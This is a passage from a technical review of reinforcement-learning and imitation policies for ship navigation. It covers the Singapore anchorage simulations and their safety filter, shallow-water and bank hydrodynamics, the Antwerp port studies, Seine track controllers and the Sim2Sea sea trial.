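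GLRP had the lowest tracking error of any method in AEW, 17 m against 23 m for flow matching, so an open-loop comparison would have ranked it first. But it reached only 53% of goals and collided in 24% of episodes, while TrAISformer reached 23% and collided in 51%. The test is somewhat unfair to both models because it requires forecasts of up to an hour, longer than either model's published horizon, and only an eighth of the AEW episodes have the full half-hour of history that the models take as input. The models' tracks also had a more basic fault that average position error barely reflects. Their sharpest turns were 5 to 17 times as tight as those in the recorded data, too tight for a ship to steer.

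#### Choosing the policy on the test months

Pham and colleagues saved several versions of each policy during training. For the results above, they picked the version with the highest arrival rate on the test months, which tends to overstate a policy's performance. They disclose this and repeat the comparison, choosing the version on October data and scoring it on November and December. Arrival rates fell by 0.19 points on average. Excluding the erratic PPO runs, no collision rate changed by more than about 1.6 points. The choice of version therefore does not explain the main findings.

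Choosing which saved version to use matters more for ReinFlow, because most of its runs in three of the four anchorage groups deteriorated late in training. In AEPBC, the last saved version collided in 52% of episodes, compared with 28% for the selected one. October data were enough to avoid the bad versions.

### A safety filter that forecasts 160 seconds

Since training did not reduce collisions, Pham and colleagues added a safety filter called Predictive Action Refinement (PAR), which has no learned part. It works as follows:

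1. The policy proposes its next four actions.
2. The filter estimates the velocity of each observed ship from its last two positions and extends its track in a straight line for 160 seconds.
3. It generates 14 alternatives to the proposal. Four slow the ship along the same path, six turn it by 8°, 16° or 24° to either side, and four head for the goal.
4. It predicts the own ship's hull under all 15 options and rejects every option in which that hull overlaps a forecast one.
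5. If the policy's proposal survives, the filter keeps it. If not, the filter takes the surviving alternative that makes the most progress toward the goal, and if nothing survives, the option with the largest predicted clearance.

The filter repeats the check every ten seconds. Within 400 m of the goal, it may also replace a safe proposal that makes too little progress.

In one AEW episode from 1 October 2024, the filter predicted after 320 seconds that the policy's proposed action would bring the hulls into contact. Seven of the 15 options were predicted to avoid contact, and the filter chose a turn with a predicted clearance of 7.3 m. Without the filter, the same policy hit an anchored ship 228 m long 100 seconds later.

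Across the anchorages, the filter removed 91% to 94% of the collisions. Arrivals stayed roughly the same, except in AWW, where they rose by a few points. But a 7.3 m gap is not a good result beside a ship of that size. The filter accepts any predicted gap, however small. In AESPA, it raised the median closest clearance from 8.5 m to 31.6 m, still less than half the clearance the recorded ships kept.

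#### Where the avoidance comes from

A further experiment suggests that the policy contributes little to collision avoidance. Pham and colleagues drew up to 256 proposals from the policy, instead of using hand-written alternatives, and discarded those with a predicted collision. With 256 proposals, this removed only 23% to 27% of collisions. It should have removed more if the policy regularly proposed a way around the other ship. The low collision rates in the table are therefore mainly evidence about the hand-written turns and slowdowns, while the learned policy supplies the route between encounters.

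A less manoeuvrable ship benefits less from the filter's manoeuvres. PAR limits them to a heading change of 3° per ten seconds and an acceleration or deceleration of 0.010 m/s². The acceleration limit is close to the 0.0127 m/s² of the 304.8 m vessel in Lercher and colleagues' simulations, and stricter than many of the smaller ships here would need. In a single-seed comparison, removing both limits lowered the collision rate in AEW from 1.1% to 0.3%, while tightening them to 2° and 0.005 m/s² raised it to 2.3%. In AESPA, removing the limits lowered the rate from 3.5% to 0.8%, and tightening them raised it to 5.7%.

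Pham and colleagues also chose PAR's settings using test data, but here the cleaner procedure, choosing them on October data, favours them. It would have led to the version without limits, which had collision rates of 0.3% to 0.9% in November and December. The published setting ranked last among the nine eligible ones because the researchers deliberately chose a stricter one that they considered more suitable for large ships. However, the limits apply only to the filter's own manoeuvres. The policy can propose manoeuvres that exceed the limits, and the filter allows these if it predicts no contact.

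#### Ten metres of noise

The filter depends heavily on accurate positions. Pham and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 m to the observed positions of the other ships, drawing a new error for each ship at every step. In AEW, the filtered policy then collided in 18.2% of episodes, hardly better than the 19.4% without the filter. With errors of 25 m, the filter made collisions more likely, and the rate rose to 26.1%. The pattern was the same in AESPA.

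The failure comes from how step 2 calculates velocity, which is by dividing the difference between two positions by ten seconds. If each position has an independent error of 10 m, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14 m, so the velocity is off by about 1.4 m/s in each direction. Over 160 seconds, that grows to a position error of about 230 m, and an anchored tanker appears to move in a new direction every ten seconds. The filter then steers away from ships that are not approaching and into ships that it has forecast to be elsewhere.

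Independent errors are close to the worst case for this calculation. A satellite receiver that is off by 10 m usually stays off in much the same direction for a while, and a constant offset cancels when the filter subtracts one position from the next. Ships also broadcast their speed and course. The noise test left these intact, but PAR does not use them for its forecasts. A filter that used them, or that averaged over more than two positions, might keep much of its benefit, though the study tested neither. Late positions did less damage than noisy ones, and the filter kept at least 95% of its reduction in collisions when positions arrived up to 30 seconds late.

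### Ships that cannot give way

As in the Froan tests, replayed traffic may make the task harder than it is in reality, and some of the simulated collisions might never happen at sea. This objection is weaker for collisions with anchored ships, which could not have moved out of the way in any case. Replay represents these ships quite well, so hitting them is a failure of the policy. In one AEW run, they accounted for 89% of the imitation policy's contacts.

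With the filter on, 94 contacts remained in that run, 56 of them with moving ships. The objection is stronger for those 56, since the other crew might have slowed or turned. The filter removed 98% of the contacts with anchored ships but only 76% of those with moving ones. Per ship that came within a nautical mile, contacts with moving ships were about seven times as frequent as contacts with anchored ones.

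#### Every ship under the same policy

In the lanes and intersections, Pham and colleagues also ran the traffic with every qualifying ship controlled by an independent copy of the policy, so these ships all responded to one another. The table gives the collision rates without the safety filter.

| Region | Imitation, one ship controlled | Imitation, all ships controlled | Plain PPO, one ship controlled | Plain PPO, all ships controlled |
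|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection 1 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 65.4% |
| Intersection 2 | 5.4% | 10.5% | 28.0% | 57.5% |
| Eastern lanes | 10.4% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 68.3% |
| Western lanes | 7.5% | 11.5% | 4.9% | 56.2% |

Results were worse when the other ships could react. For imitation, part of the increase comes from how contacts are counted. A contact between two controlled ships counts against both, and an error by either can cause it, so the contact rate would roughly double even if no ship reacted to another. The rates doubled in the intersections but rose by about half or less in the lanes, which may mean that ships there avoided one another to some extent.

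In the western lanes, with one ship controlled, plain PPO reached 99.7% of goals, had a lower collision rate than imitation, and passed other ships at a greater distance, with a median closest clearance of 729 m against 504 m. But its tracking error was 12 times as large, so it was reaching the goal by a route that the recorded ships did not take. Such a route can be nearly empty when the other ships are replayed and keep to their usual tracks. When every ship follows the same policy, the route is no longer empty, and the collision rate rises to 56%. Testing against replayed traffic had hidden this fault. Rule 10, under which ships follow the flow of their lane, exists largely to prevent this kind of behaviour.

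#### Target ships that follow the rules

Reactive traffic can consist of copies of the policy under test, but it can also follow explicit rules. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes target ships of this second kind, with no learned part. Each ship checks whether it would collide with another if both held their velocities for a set time. If so, it classifies the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking from the two ships' relative positions and headings. A give-way ship receives extra waypoints that take it clearly out of the other's path, while a stand-on ship holds its course and speed. A controller then steers the ship along its waypoints by repeatedly planning a short distance ahead, within the limits of that type of vessel.

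Krasowski and colleagues tested the model in 4,049 critical scenarios. When every ship ran the model, there were no collisions and about 97% of the ships reached their goals. This result does not show that their ships are safer than the Singapore policies, because the scenarios are in open water, without land or anchored ships, and every vessel interprets the rules the same way. Krasowski and colleagues also omit the Rule 17 duty to act at the last moment when the other ship fails to give way, reasoning that it is unnecessary if all ships comply. That assumption fails in mixed traffic, which they also test with recorded and hand-made tracks, so a stand-on ship may hold its course toward a vessel that will not turn.

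The collision rate of a learned policy therefore depends a great deal on the other ships in the simulation. Rule-following target ships can make the policy look safer than it is, because in a head-on encounter the other ship's turn to starboard may clear the own ship even if the policy does nothing. Replayed ships can make the policy look less safe than it is in a close encounter and, as the western lanes showed, safer than it is when it leaves the normal route. Pham and colleagues leave adding rule-following ships to their simulator for future work, and name Krasowski and colleagues' model as a candidate. Running one frozen policy against all three kinds of traffic would show how much of its collision rate is due to the policy itself.

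### Errors that enter with the AIS record

The simulator's recorded traffic contains only what AIS reported and what processing made of it. Straight-line interpolation between the three-minute reports keeps a ship's speed constant from one report to the next, with a jump at each report. Position jitter adds further jumps. These jumps appear in the recorded tracks as hard braking, which peaks at 0.56 m/s² in an average AEW passage, enough to stop a ship from 5 m/s in nine seconds. A policy that imitates the record may learn such jumps as if they were manoeuvres, and comparing its movements with the recorded extremes does not prove that a real ship could make them.

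The traffic record also has gaps. Reception failed on 31 days of the year, typically for about 47 minutes at a time, and the simulator cannot register a collision with a ship whose position is missing. Some beams are also estimates, because missing values were replaced with the median for the type of ship.

When Pham and colleagues replayed the recorded passages through the simulator, none of the ships in the four anchorages hit another. The learned policies' collisions are therefore not simply the result of inaccurate positions or oversized hulls in the data.

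That clean result depends on using the recorded headings. In an alternative motion model, Water-track, a ship always points in the direction it moves through the water. The replayed ships follow the same positions as before, but 1.7% of them now collide in AEW and 2.0% in AESPA. None of these collisions really happened, and the hulls overlap only because some of them point the wrong way. The filter's results use the recorded headings, so this error does not explain the collisions that remain with the filter on. But the error is about as large as those remaining collision rates, and a claimed difference of one or two percentage points between policies could disappear if the simulator oriented hulls differently.

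Two more models are meant to make the motion more ship-like. The first, Port-glide, keeps the recorded heading and allows thrust only forward along it, because a normal ship cannot drive itself sideways. Real ships do drift sideways, however, and the model discards that movement. With that drift removed, even the recorded passages reach only 40% of their goals in AEW and 23% in AESPA. The second, a simplified Nomoto model, makes the turn lag behind the steering command.

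Under the Water-track and Nomoto motion models, the imitation policy arrives about as often as under the default model and collides slightly more often, in 23% to 24% of AEW episodes and 47% of AESPA episodes. The main findings therefore hold when the motion model changes, although none of the four models includes the forces on the hull or has a parameter fitted to a real ship.

Leaving the sea current out of training matters more. Pham and colleagues took a policy trained in still water and tested it with a current from an ocean model. Arrivals fell from 89% to 65% in AEW and from 93% to 61% in AESPA, while collisions rose to 32% and 56%. Turning the filter on cut collisions to 1.9% and 4.4%, a reduction of more than 90% in both areas. The filter had an advantage, because its forecasts were given the current at the ship's position.

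### ShipNaviSim in the approach to Houston

Van den Broek (2026), in *How to Train Your Ship Traffic Model*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied ShipNaviSim to another confined waterway, the Houston Ship Channel at Bolivar Roads, near Galveston, Texas. Planners want to build a large storm surge gate there and need to know how ships would behave around it. Most traffic keeps to the channel, but other vessels constantly cross it, especially the ferry between Galveston and Point Bolivar.

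The simulated ships headed for their goals in a plausible way, but their speed, sideways drift, turning and acceleration did not consistently match the AIS data. Van den Broek concludes that this limits the model's use for quantitative predictions. Adding intermediate goals along the route made the ships follow the channel much better, which suggests that the recorded tracks and a distant destination were not enough to teach the policy where the channel runs.

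Van den Broek also interviewed expert navigators, who described the limits they work within at Bolivar Roads and how they expected traffic to change once the gate was built, which AIS records could not show. Their answers helped to set the requirements for a traffic model. The evaluation of ShipNaviSim, the Singapore simulator, has no comparable expert input. Its metrics compare ships with their recorded tracks but do not include a pilot's judgement of whether a manoeuvre was sensible.

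A policy trained on past traffic has no experience of a new structure, so van den Broek added a safety layer that keeps the ship away from obstacles while changing the policy's actions as little as possible. The layer reduced the number of ships that ran into the coastline or the planned gate, but it remained unreliable in head-on encounters and dense traffic. Both would probably become more common if a gate narrowed the channel.

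## Wind, current and shallow water on inland waterways

The motion models that Pham and colleagues compared for Singapore all leave out the forces of the water on the hull. On a river or canal, the bottom and the banks are close enough to change how a ship floats and steers. A policy trained without those effects may mispredict the motion of both its own ship and the traffic around it.

### Two ways to model a ship's motion

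The Nomoto model, named after the Japanese engineer Kensaku Nomoto, is the steering equation T·(dr/dt) + r = K·δ. K sets how fast the ship eventually turns for a given rudder angle δ, and T sets how long it takes to build up that turn. If the helmsman puts the rudder over and holds it there, the rate of turn after t seconds is

r(t) = K·δ·(1 − e^(−t/T))

With K = 0.05 per second, T = 20 seconds and 10° of rudder, the ship settles at a turn rate of 0.5° per second. After 20 seconds it has reached only 63% of that rate and has turned less than 4°. At 4 m/s, its steady turning circle has a radius of about 460 m.

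Engineers can estimate the equation's two constants, K and T, from a short steering trial, but the values hold for only one speed, loading and water depth. The equation also leaves out sideways drift, the speed a ship loses in a turn, and the effect of the propeller.

The MMG model, named after the Maneuvering Modeling Group, builds up the motion from separate forces instead. *Towards Real-World Validation of a Physics-Based Ship Motion Prediction Model* (2025) traces it to work by Ogawa and colleagues in 1977, which Yasukawa and Yoshimura later extended. Paulig and Okhrin (2023), in *Robust Path Following on Rivers Using Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, use the extended version to train a policy that steers along rivers. It has one equation each for forward motion, sideways motion and turning:

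(m + mₓ)·(du/dt) − (m + m_y)·v·r − x_G·m·r² = X

(m + m_y)·(dv/dt) + (m + mₓ)·u·r + x_G·m·(dr/dt) = Y

(I + x_G²·m + J)·(dr/dt) + x_G·m·(dv/dt + u·r) = N

The ship has mass m, forward speed u, sideways speed v and moment of inertia I, and its centre of gravity lies a distance x_G ahead of midships. A moving hull also has to push water out of the way, which makes it behave as if it were heavier. The terms mₓ, m_y and J account for that. On the right are the total forward force X, sideways force Y and turning moment N, which the model splits among the hull (H), propeller (P) and rudder (R):

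X = X_H + X_P + X_R

Y = Y_H + Y_R

N = N_H + N_R

The split lets engineers study each part separately and see how the parts interact. For example, the propeller speeds up the water flowing past the rudder, so a burst of engine power makes the ship steer better.

In this form the ship moves only in the horizontal plane, so it cannot sink deeper or roll. Wind, current and shallow water are optional additions. *System Parameter Exploration of Ship Maneuvering Model for Automatic Docking / Berthing* (2021) adds a wind force, whereas *A Circle Grid-based Approach for Obstacle Avoidance Motion Planning* (2022) assumes no wind, current or waves. Knowing that a simulator "uses MMG" is therefore not enough to judge whether it is suitable for a canal.

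The model also needs many coefficients, which usually come from towing a scale model in a tank. Water flows differently around a small hull than around a full-sized one, and engineers can correct for only some of the difference. When measurements are missing, they borrow values from other ships. *Development of a Mathematical Model for Harbor-Maneuvers to Realize Modeling Automation* (2023) describes a harbour model that used substitute values for more than half of its parameters. Its developers still considered it accurate enough, because an automatic berthing controller trained with it worked on a scale model. That test is reasonable evidence that the model is adequate for berthing that vessel, but not for taking a loaded ship past another in a canal.

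### What the bottom and the banks do

A moving ship pushes water aside, and the water flows back past the hull. In shallow water, the gap under the keel is small, so the water speeds up as it passes through and its pressure drops. This makes the ship sink deeper, an effect mariners call squat.

Engineers compare a ship's speed U with the speed of long waves in water of depth h, using the depth Froude number:

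Fr = U / √(g·h)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Shallow-water effects grow as this number rises toward 1, and cargo ships normally stay well below that. The ratio of depth to draught matters too, because it determines how much room the water has under the hull.

C. B. Barrass, a specialist in ship squat, proposed two simple formulas for ships with little water under the keel:

- open shallow water: squat ≈ C·V² / 100
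- confined channels: squat ≈ C·V² / 50

Squat is in metres and V is the speed through the water in knots. C is the block coefficient, which is the volume of the underwater hull divided by the product of the ship's length, beam and draught. It is about 0.8 for a full-bodied tanker or bulk carrier. At 10 knots, such a ship squats about 0.8 m in open shallow water and 1.6 m in a confined channel.

Suppose the ship draws 10 m and the channel is 11.5 m deep, leaving 1.5 m of water under the keel at rest. At 10 knots the depth Froude number is about 0.48, which looks moderate. At that speed the ship would still have 0.7 m under its keel in open water of the same depth, but it would touch the bottom in the confined channel. Slowing to 5 knots would reduce squat in the channel to 0.4 m, because squat grows with the square of speed.

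A policy trained in deep water has never received a penalty for going too fast over a shallow bottom. It is rewarded for progress, so training favours holding 10 knots. Comparing the ship's draught with the charted depth would not prevent the grounding either, because the channel is deep enough for the ship at rest. Some policies could not slow the ship even if they detected the danger. Paulig and Okhrin's policy, for instance, controls only the rudder while the propeller turns at a constant rate.

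Shallow water also generally makes a ship turn more slowly. If it lowered K by a third in the Nomoto example and left T unchanged, the turning radius would grow from about 460 m to 690 m. A 30° turn would take about 30 seconds longer, and the ship would travel another 120 m in that time. A policy that had learned to start turning at a certain distance from a bend would start too late.

Paulig and Okhrin build this effect into training. They correct the hull, propeller and rudder forces for depth, and give the policy the depth of water under the keel and the direction of the current as inputs. Their ship is a 64 m version of a well-studied tanker, with a draught of 4.16 m. In standard zigzag and turning tests, it manoeuvred noticeably worse when the water was only 1.2 times as deep as its draught. They report that the policy still followed its path accurately in simulations based on data from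 parts of the Rhine not used in training, though there were no other ships to avoid.

Even this model cannot represent a grounding caused by squat, because it has no vertical motion. In the shallow-water tests, the ship has about 0.83 m under its keel and starts at 4 m/s, or 7.8 knots. Barrass's formulas give a squat of 0.49 m in open water and 0.98 m in a confined channel, where the ship would hit the bottom.

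#### Banks and passing ships

When a ship moves close to a bank, pressure builds up between the bow and the bank and pushes the bow away, an effect mariners call bank cushion. Farther aft, water speeds up through the narrow gap and its pressure falls, which draws the stern toward the bank. This second effect is called bank suction. Together, the two forces can swing the ship toward the opposite bank, so a helmsman may need to hold some rudder toward the nearer bank to go straight.

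Two ships passing close together affect each other in a similar way. High pressure pushes their bows apart as they meet, and low pressure draws the hulls together when they are side by side. The effect depends on how long they stay alongside. Two 110 m vessels meeting at 4 m/s each are alongside for less than half a minute, but if one overtakes the other at a difference of 1 m/s, this rises to nearly four minutes. A collision test that checks only for hull overlap ignores this interaction. The Singapore safety filter, for example, accepted a predicted gap of 7.3 m beside a 228 m ship in a simulator that modelled no force between the two.

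The container ship Ever Given, 400 m long and 58.8 m wide, probably experienced squat and bank effects before it blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021. According to the Panama Maritime Authority's *Marine Safety Investigation Report Grounding of MV Ever Given at Suez Canal* (2023), the ship was close to the port bank and moving at about 13 knots over the ground when it began to swing quickly to starboard. The canal's limit was 8.64 knots. The swing continued despite orders for hard port rudder, and about three minutes later the ship ran into the opposite bank.

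The pilots had increased speed to help with steering, which also strengthened the squat and bank effects. The investigators found no mechanical fault and considered these hydrodynamic effects the most probable explanation, though they also blamed changing wind and hard helm orders. They did not calculate the forces, so the accident illustrates how the effects work but not how much they contributed.

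A policy trained without bank forces could make similar mistakes. In its simulator, more speed always makes the rudder more effective, so speeding up helps the ship recover from a drift. Steering away from a nearby bank is also safe in the simulator, but in a real canal it would add to the swing that bank forces cause.

### The Antwerp port studies

*Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Autonomous Shipping* (Lesy, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) examines a related problem, the change in a vessel's handling after it takes on cargo. The researchers trained policies in an adapted version of MOOS-IvP, an open-source simulator for marine vehicles, that generates random port layouts. The policy controlled thrust and rudder, and had to reach a goal using a ranging sensor to detect walls and other vessels.

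The researchers compared two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and MuZero. SAC rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. MuZero learns a model of how the simulator responds and uses it to plan ahead. After training, the researchers changed the vessel's mass, which had been 175 tonnes, or its turn-rate constant, which had been 70, without retraining the policies.

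SAC and MuZero reached similar rewards on the original vessel, though SAC needed far less training. As the vessel got heavier, MuZero's performance fell quickly, while SAC tolerated larger increases. MuZero did better on lighter vessels. SAC was generally better when the turn rate changed, and still earned decent rewards at ten times the original value. Lesy and colleagues attribute SAC's robustness to the varied actions it learned from. MuZero may also have done worse on heavier vessels because its internal model was fitted to the original mass and made wrong predictions for them, but they did not test this.

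They also report that the policies successfully navigated ports not used in training. However, they measure performance by average reward and give no arrival or collision rates, so it is unclear how often a vessel reached its goal safely.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because its motion model is so simple. Acceleration is thrust divided by mass, with no drag, so a vessel coasts forever once the engine stops. The rudder changes the rate of turn by the same amount whatever the vessel's speed or mass. Loading cargo makes the simulated vessel slower to accelerate and brake but does not affect its steering or draught. The equations don't include wind, current or water depth, and the study's "robustness to environmental disturbances" refers only to robustness to changes in two numbers.

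#### Learning from stored voyages

In *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vessel Navigation*, Lesy, Mercelis and Anwar (2025) used the same family of simulated ports to test offline learning, in which a policy learns from stored data without practising in the environment. This could eventually let developers use records from real vessels. The researchers added a drag force to the model, ½·ρ·v²·C_D·A, where ρ is the density of water, v the vessel's speed, C_D a drag coefficient set to 1 as a cautious estimate, and A the cross-sectional area. The model still has no shallow-water forces.

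One offline method, behaviour cloning, simply imitates the stored actions. The other, conservative Q-learning (CQL), estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. Such estimates tend to be too optimistic about actions that the data do not contain, so CQL adds a penalty to its training loss:

α × [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions ]

The first term in the brackets is close to the highest value of any action. Training reduces the whole expression, which pushes down the values of untried actions relative to recorded ones. The constant α controls the strength of this effect. Unlike cloning, CQL could in principle improve on the policy that produced the data.

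Neither behaviour cloning nor CQL clearly improved on the policy that supplied its data. The main dataset contained 500,000 steps by a trained SAC policy that reached its goal without a collision in 66.3% of episodes. In 500 test episodes each, behaviour cloning succeeded 70.6% of the time and CQL 68.4%, and differences of this size could be due to chance. With data from a half-trained policy that succeeded 31.5% of the time, cloning reached 32.9% and CQL 31.5%. Both methods almost always failed when trained on random actions.

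The offline policies were also about as robust as SAC to changes in mass and turn rate. This is unsurprising for the cloned policy, because its actions were nearly identical to those of the SAC policy, with a mean squared difference of 0.0005 on a scale from −1 to 1. The result shows that cloning can preserve a policy's robustness when data are plentiful, but not that data from real skippers would produce a robust policy, because another policy in the same simulator generated all the training data.

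Heavier vessels hit stationary obstacles more often because they could not slow down in time. The findings on turning are less consistent. In the 2024 study, lowering the turn rate reduced rewards faster than raising it did. In the 2025 study, collision rates stayed stable at lower turn rates and rose at higher ones. The results may differ partly because the studies used different measures, since a vessel that turns slowly can fail by running out of time without hitting anything. The lower turn rates are the ones relevant to shallow water, and their effect is unclear from these two studies.

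### What ASVSim adds

The Antwerp group has since built a much more detailed open-source simulator for ports and inland waterways, described in *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (Lesy, Herremans and colleagues, 2026). It includes realistic camera images, radar, laser rangefinders, wind and current. A vessel's motion depends on its mass, drag and thrusters, and current acts through the hull's speed relative to the water. The simulator comes with four vessel models, including a small passenger ferry and a full-scale cargo ship.

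The cargo ship also has an optional correction for shallow water, but it applies only when the draught is at most 80% of the water depth. The squat example above, with a 10 m draught in 11.5 m of water, and Paulig and Okhrin's shallow-water tests both fall outside that range.

ASVSim models motion only in the horizontal plane, so a simulated ship cannot squat and touch the bottom. It has no wave forces, and Lesy and colleagues describe no forces from banks or passing ships. They assume that the current is roughly constant over short periods, which is less realistic at a river bend or behind a pier, where the current can differ between bow and stern. The simulated radar omits reflections from the water surface and multiple echoes from structures. The researchers recommend the simulator for prototyping and training but consider real-world tests necessary before deployment.

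They also trained a policy to steer the ferry through randomly generated port channels with buoys and moving vessels. In ten episodes in each of 25 new channels, it reached the goal in 57.2% of episodes and collided in the other 42.8%. Its success rate was already only about 60% at the end of training, so the new channel shapes made little difference.

Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, because obstacles could appear directly in front of the ferry. The policy could not reverse or use a bow thruster, and could turn the rear thruster to only 4% of its maximum angle in either direction. Lesy and colleagues imposed these limits to prevent ineffective and unstable actions, and suggest that a wider choice of manoeuvres would reduce collisions. It is hard to tell how many collisions resulted from the policy's choices without a count of the episodes in which the ferry could have avoided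 one. The experiment used the ferry, not the cargo ship, so it did not test a learned policy with the shallow-water correction.

### Under the bridges of Paris

The simulators at Flanders Hydraulics, a Belgian research institute, do include forces from shallow water, banks and passing ships. In *Simulation and Application of Model-Based and Model-Free Track Controllers for Ship Manoeuvring*, Eloot, Cisneros and colleagues (2025) used one to simulate a 110 m container vessel following a set track along the Seine in Paris. The route passes under narrow bridge arches and zigzags between two islands. There was no other traffic, and none of the controllers they compared on the Seine was learned.

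The model-based controller predicts where the ship will go under different rudder and propeller settings, including the effects of banks and current. It looks about 50 seconds ahead and chooses the setting with the lowest cost:

cost = 5·e_F² + 5·e_M² + e_A²

where e_F, e_M and e_A are the distances of the bow, middle and stern from the track. The two model-free controllers react to heading errors without predicting the ship's motion. One is a PID controller, which sets the rudder from the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of turn. The other is a fuzzy controller, which applies a set of rules to the error and how fast it is changing.

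| Who or what steered | Draught | River level at the gauge | Mean distance from track | Largest distance from track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based controller | 1.7 m | 1.2 m | 2.45 m | 9.20 m |
| Fuzzy controller | 1.7 m | 1.2 m | 4.60 m | 18.43 m |
| PID controller | 1.7 m | 1.2 m | 5.65 m | 20.64 m |
| Model-based controller, higher speed | 1.7 m | 2.8 m | 5.19 m | 14.50 m |
| Model-based controller, higher speed | 2.8 m | 2.8 m | 3.19 m | 11.11 m |
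| Professional skipper | 1.7 m | 2.8 m | 2.83 m | 9.04 m |

At the lower river level, the model-based controller stayed about twice as close to the track as the other two, which both swung wide after narrow arches and touched a bridge. The comparison favours the model-based controller because it could adjust the ship's speed, while the others ran the propeller at a constant rate, and because it made its predictions with the institute's own detailed ship models. Its predictions would be less accurate on a real ship.

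With the same draught and the higher river level, the skipper stayed much closer to the track than the model-based controller, using larger and more frequent rudder movements. Yet the skipper hit a bridge pillar at the Pont Neuf in that run, while the controller had no reported collision despite its larger average error. An error of a few metres is harmless in the middle of the river but can cause a collision under an arch, so average track error is a poor substitute for checking the clearance at each bridge.

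At the higher river level, loading the vessel more deeply reduced its drift in the wind and current, and its mean error fell from 5.19 m to 3.19 m under the same settings. A deeper draught leaves less water under the keel but can make a vessel easier to hold on track.

#### A learned policy in a more detailed simulator

Detailed models like these require hundreds or thousands of towing-tank tests, and most ships have no such model. Eloot and colleagues therefore trained a policy in a simple simulator and then tested it in the detailed Flanders Hydraulics simulator. They used PPO to train it to follow a track on a rough two-dimensional version of the Western Scheldt, a wide estuary between Belgium and the sea. The training simulator used linear equations of motion that neglected inertial and centripetal forces.

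| Test simulator | Mean distance from track | Largest distance from track |
|---|---|---|
| Simple training simulator | 0.57 m | 3.95 m |
| Detailed simulator, no wind or current | 21.38 m | 54.24 m |
| Detailed simulator, wind only | 24.91 m | 60.66 m |
| Detailed simulator, wind and current | 46.60 m | 164.28 m |

The mean error grew by a factor of 37 before the researchers added any wind or current. Wind then added 3.5 m to the error, and current added nearly 22 m. Training with wind and current in the original simulator could have reduced those later increases, but not the first one, which came from changing how the ship and its surroundings were modelled.

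Eloot and colleagues call the experiment a proof of principle and plan to train later policies in stages with increasingly detailed models. Their test does not separate the effects of shallow water and banks from those of the missing inertia, so a better deep-water model might have removed much of the initial error. Running the same policy in the detailed simulator with the shallow-water and bank forces switched off would show how much.

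## A policy trained in simulation and sailed on a 17-ton vessel

Eloot and colleagues moved a learned policy from a simple simulator to a detailed one. Cui and colleagues put theirs on a 17-ton unmanned vessel with no further training at sea. Their system, Sim2Sea, published in March 2026, is the only learned avoidance policy described so far that has steered a real vessel. But the trial took place in open water, and the coastlines and fixed obstacles existed only in the vessel's software.

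### A simulator for thousands of vessels at once

Sim2Sea's simulator runs many vessels in parallel on a graphics processor. In one benchmark using the MMG equations, it moved 65,536 vessels through 50 commands each in 0.028 seconds. Cui and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 700 times by comparing their best arrangement on a graphics processor with the slowest on an ordinary processor. With the same arrangement on both, the graphics processor was 18 times as fast. The benchmark covers only the ships' motion, so full training runs more slowly.

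The simulator checks for collisions along the whole path a vessel sweeps between two steps, so a fast boat cannot pass through a thin breakwater without registering a collision. The Singapore simulator, by contrast, checks for contact only every ten seconds.

The policy chooses among eighteen headings about 20° apart, and a conventional controller turns the chosen heading into steering commands. The policy receives information about its surroundings in two forms, and a separate branch of the network processes each one.

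The first branch receives a short list of numbers. Each obstacle closer than a safety radius d₀ contributes a repulsion, based on the function

U(d) = α · log(d/d₀) · (d₀ − d)²

where d is the distance to the obstacle and α sets the strength. The policy receives the gradient, which measures how steeply U changes with distance. The gradient is zero at the safety radius and about ten times as strong at a tenth of that radius as at half of it. The simulator combines the gradients of all nearby ships into one input and those of all coastlines into another, so the list stays the same length however many obstacles there are. Some information is lost in the process. For example, the gradients of two ships equally close on opposite sides can cancel out.

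The second branch helps with this problem because it receives a picture of the area from above, drawn from the chart, AIS and radar.

The first branch also uses a transformer, a type of network that relates the items in a sequence to one another, to process the last several observations together. A single observation gives the vessel's position and heading but not the current. Over several observations, the difference between the vessel's heading and its direction of travel makes the current detectable.

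### Removing headings before the policy chooses

Before the policy chooses a heading, an action mask, which has no learned part, removes the headings that a simple forecast predicts to be unsafe. For other ships, the mask uses the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if both vessels held course and speed. It removes a heading if the resulting velocity is in that set and the collision would happen within a short time horizon. For coastlines, it extends the vessel's path in a straight line and removes the heading if the path crosses land or passes too close to it.

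The network gives each heading i a score zᵢ, and the mask mᵢ is 1 for a permitted heading and 0 for a removed one. The probability of choosing heading i is then

mᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ mⱼ · exp(zⱼ)

The Singapore safety filter corrected a policy after training, but this mask also operates during training. The policy spends less practice on headings that lead straight into an obstacle, and Cui and colleagues found that this roughly halved the training needed. But the policy gets little practice without the mask and probably depends on it.

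The example horizon in the paper is five control steps. On the real vessel, which made one decision a second at 10 knots, that would be five seconds, or about 26 m of travel. The Singapore filter forecast 160 seconds ahead. Five seconds may be enough for a small, agile boat but not for a large ship. The paper's forecast also assumes that the vessel takes up its new heading at once. The published algorithm has no rule for when all eighteen headings are unsafe, and its formula then divides by zero.

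### Randomizing the current

Domain randomization means varying the simulator's conditions during training so that the policy does not depend on one exact setting. Cui and colleagues add small random errors to the observations and commands, but they consider variation in the current more important. Their formula for it is

v_current = A · f(t) · d_main + ε · d_random(t)

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a main direction d_main and a peak speed A. The multiplier f(t) then fluctuates between 0.8 and 1.0, and the second term adds a small disturbance of size ε whose direction keeps changing.

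Suppose A is 1 m/s and the main flow runs across the vessel's route. A vessel that travels 2 km at 10 knots without correcting for the current would drift about 350 m sideways. No fixed correction works in training, because each episode has a different current. The policy has to infer the current from the vessel's recent motion, so randomization is much more useful to a policy with memory.

The formula reflects the observation that currents near the shore often keep the same main direction for a while. But it has no term for position, so the current is the same everywhere on the map. At a real harbour entrance, the water may run fast through the gap and be almost still behind the breakwater. Cui and colleagues also describe no variation in wind or in the vessel's handling, whereas Lesy and colleagues changed the handling in their Antwerp tests.

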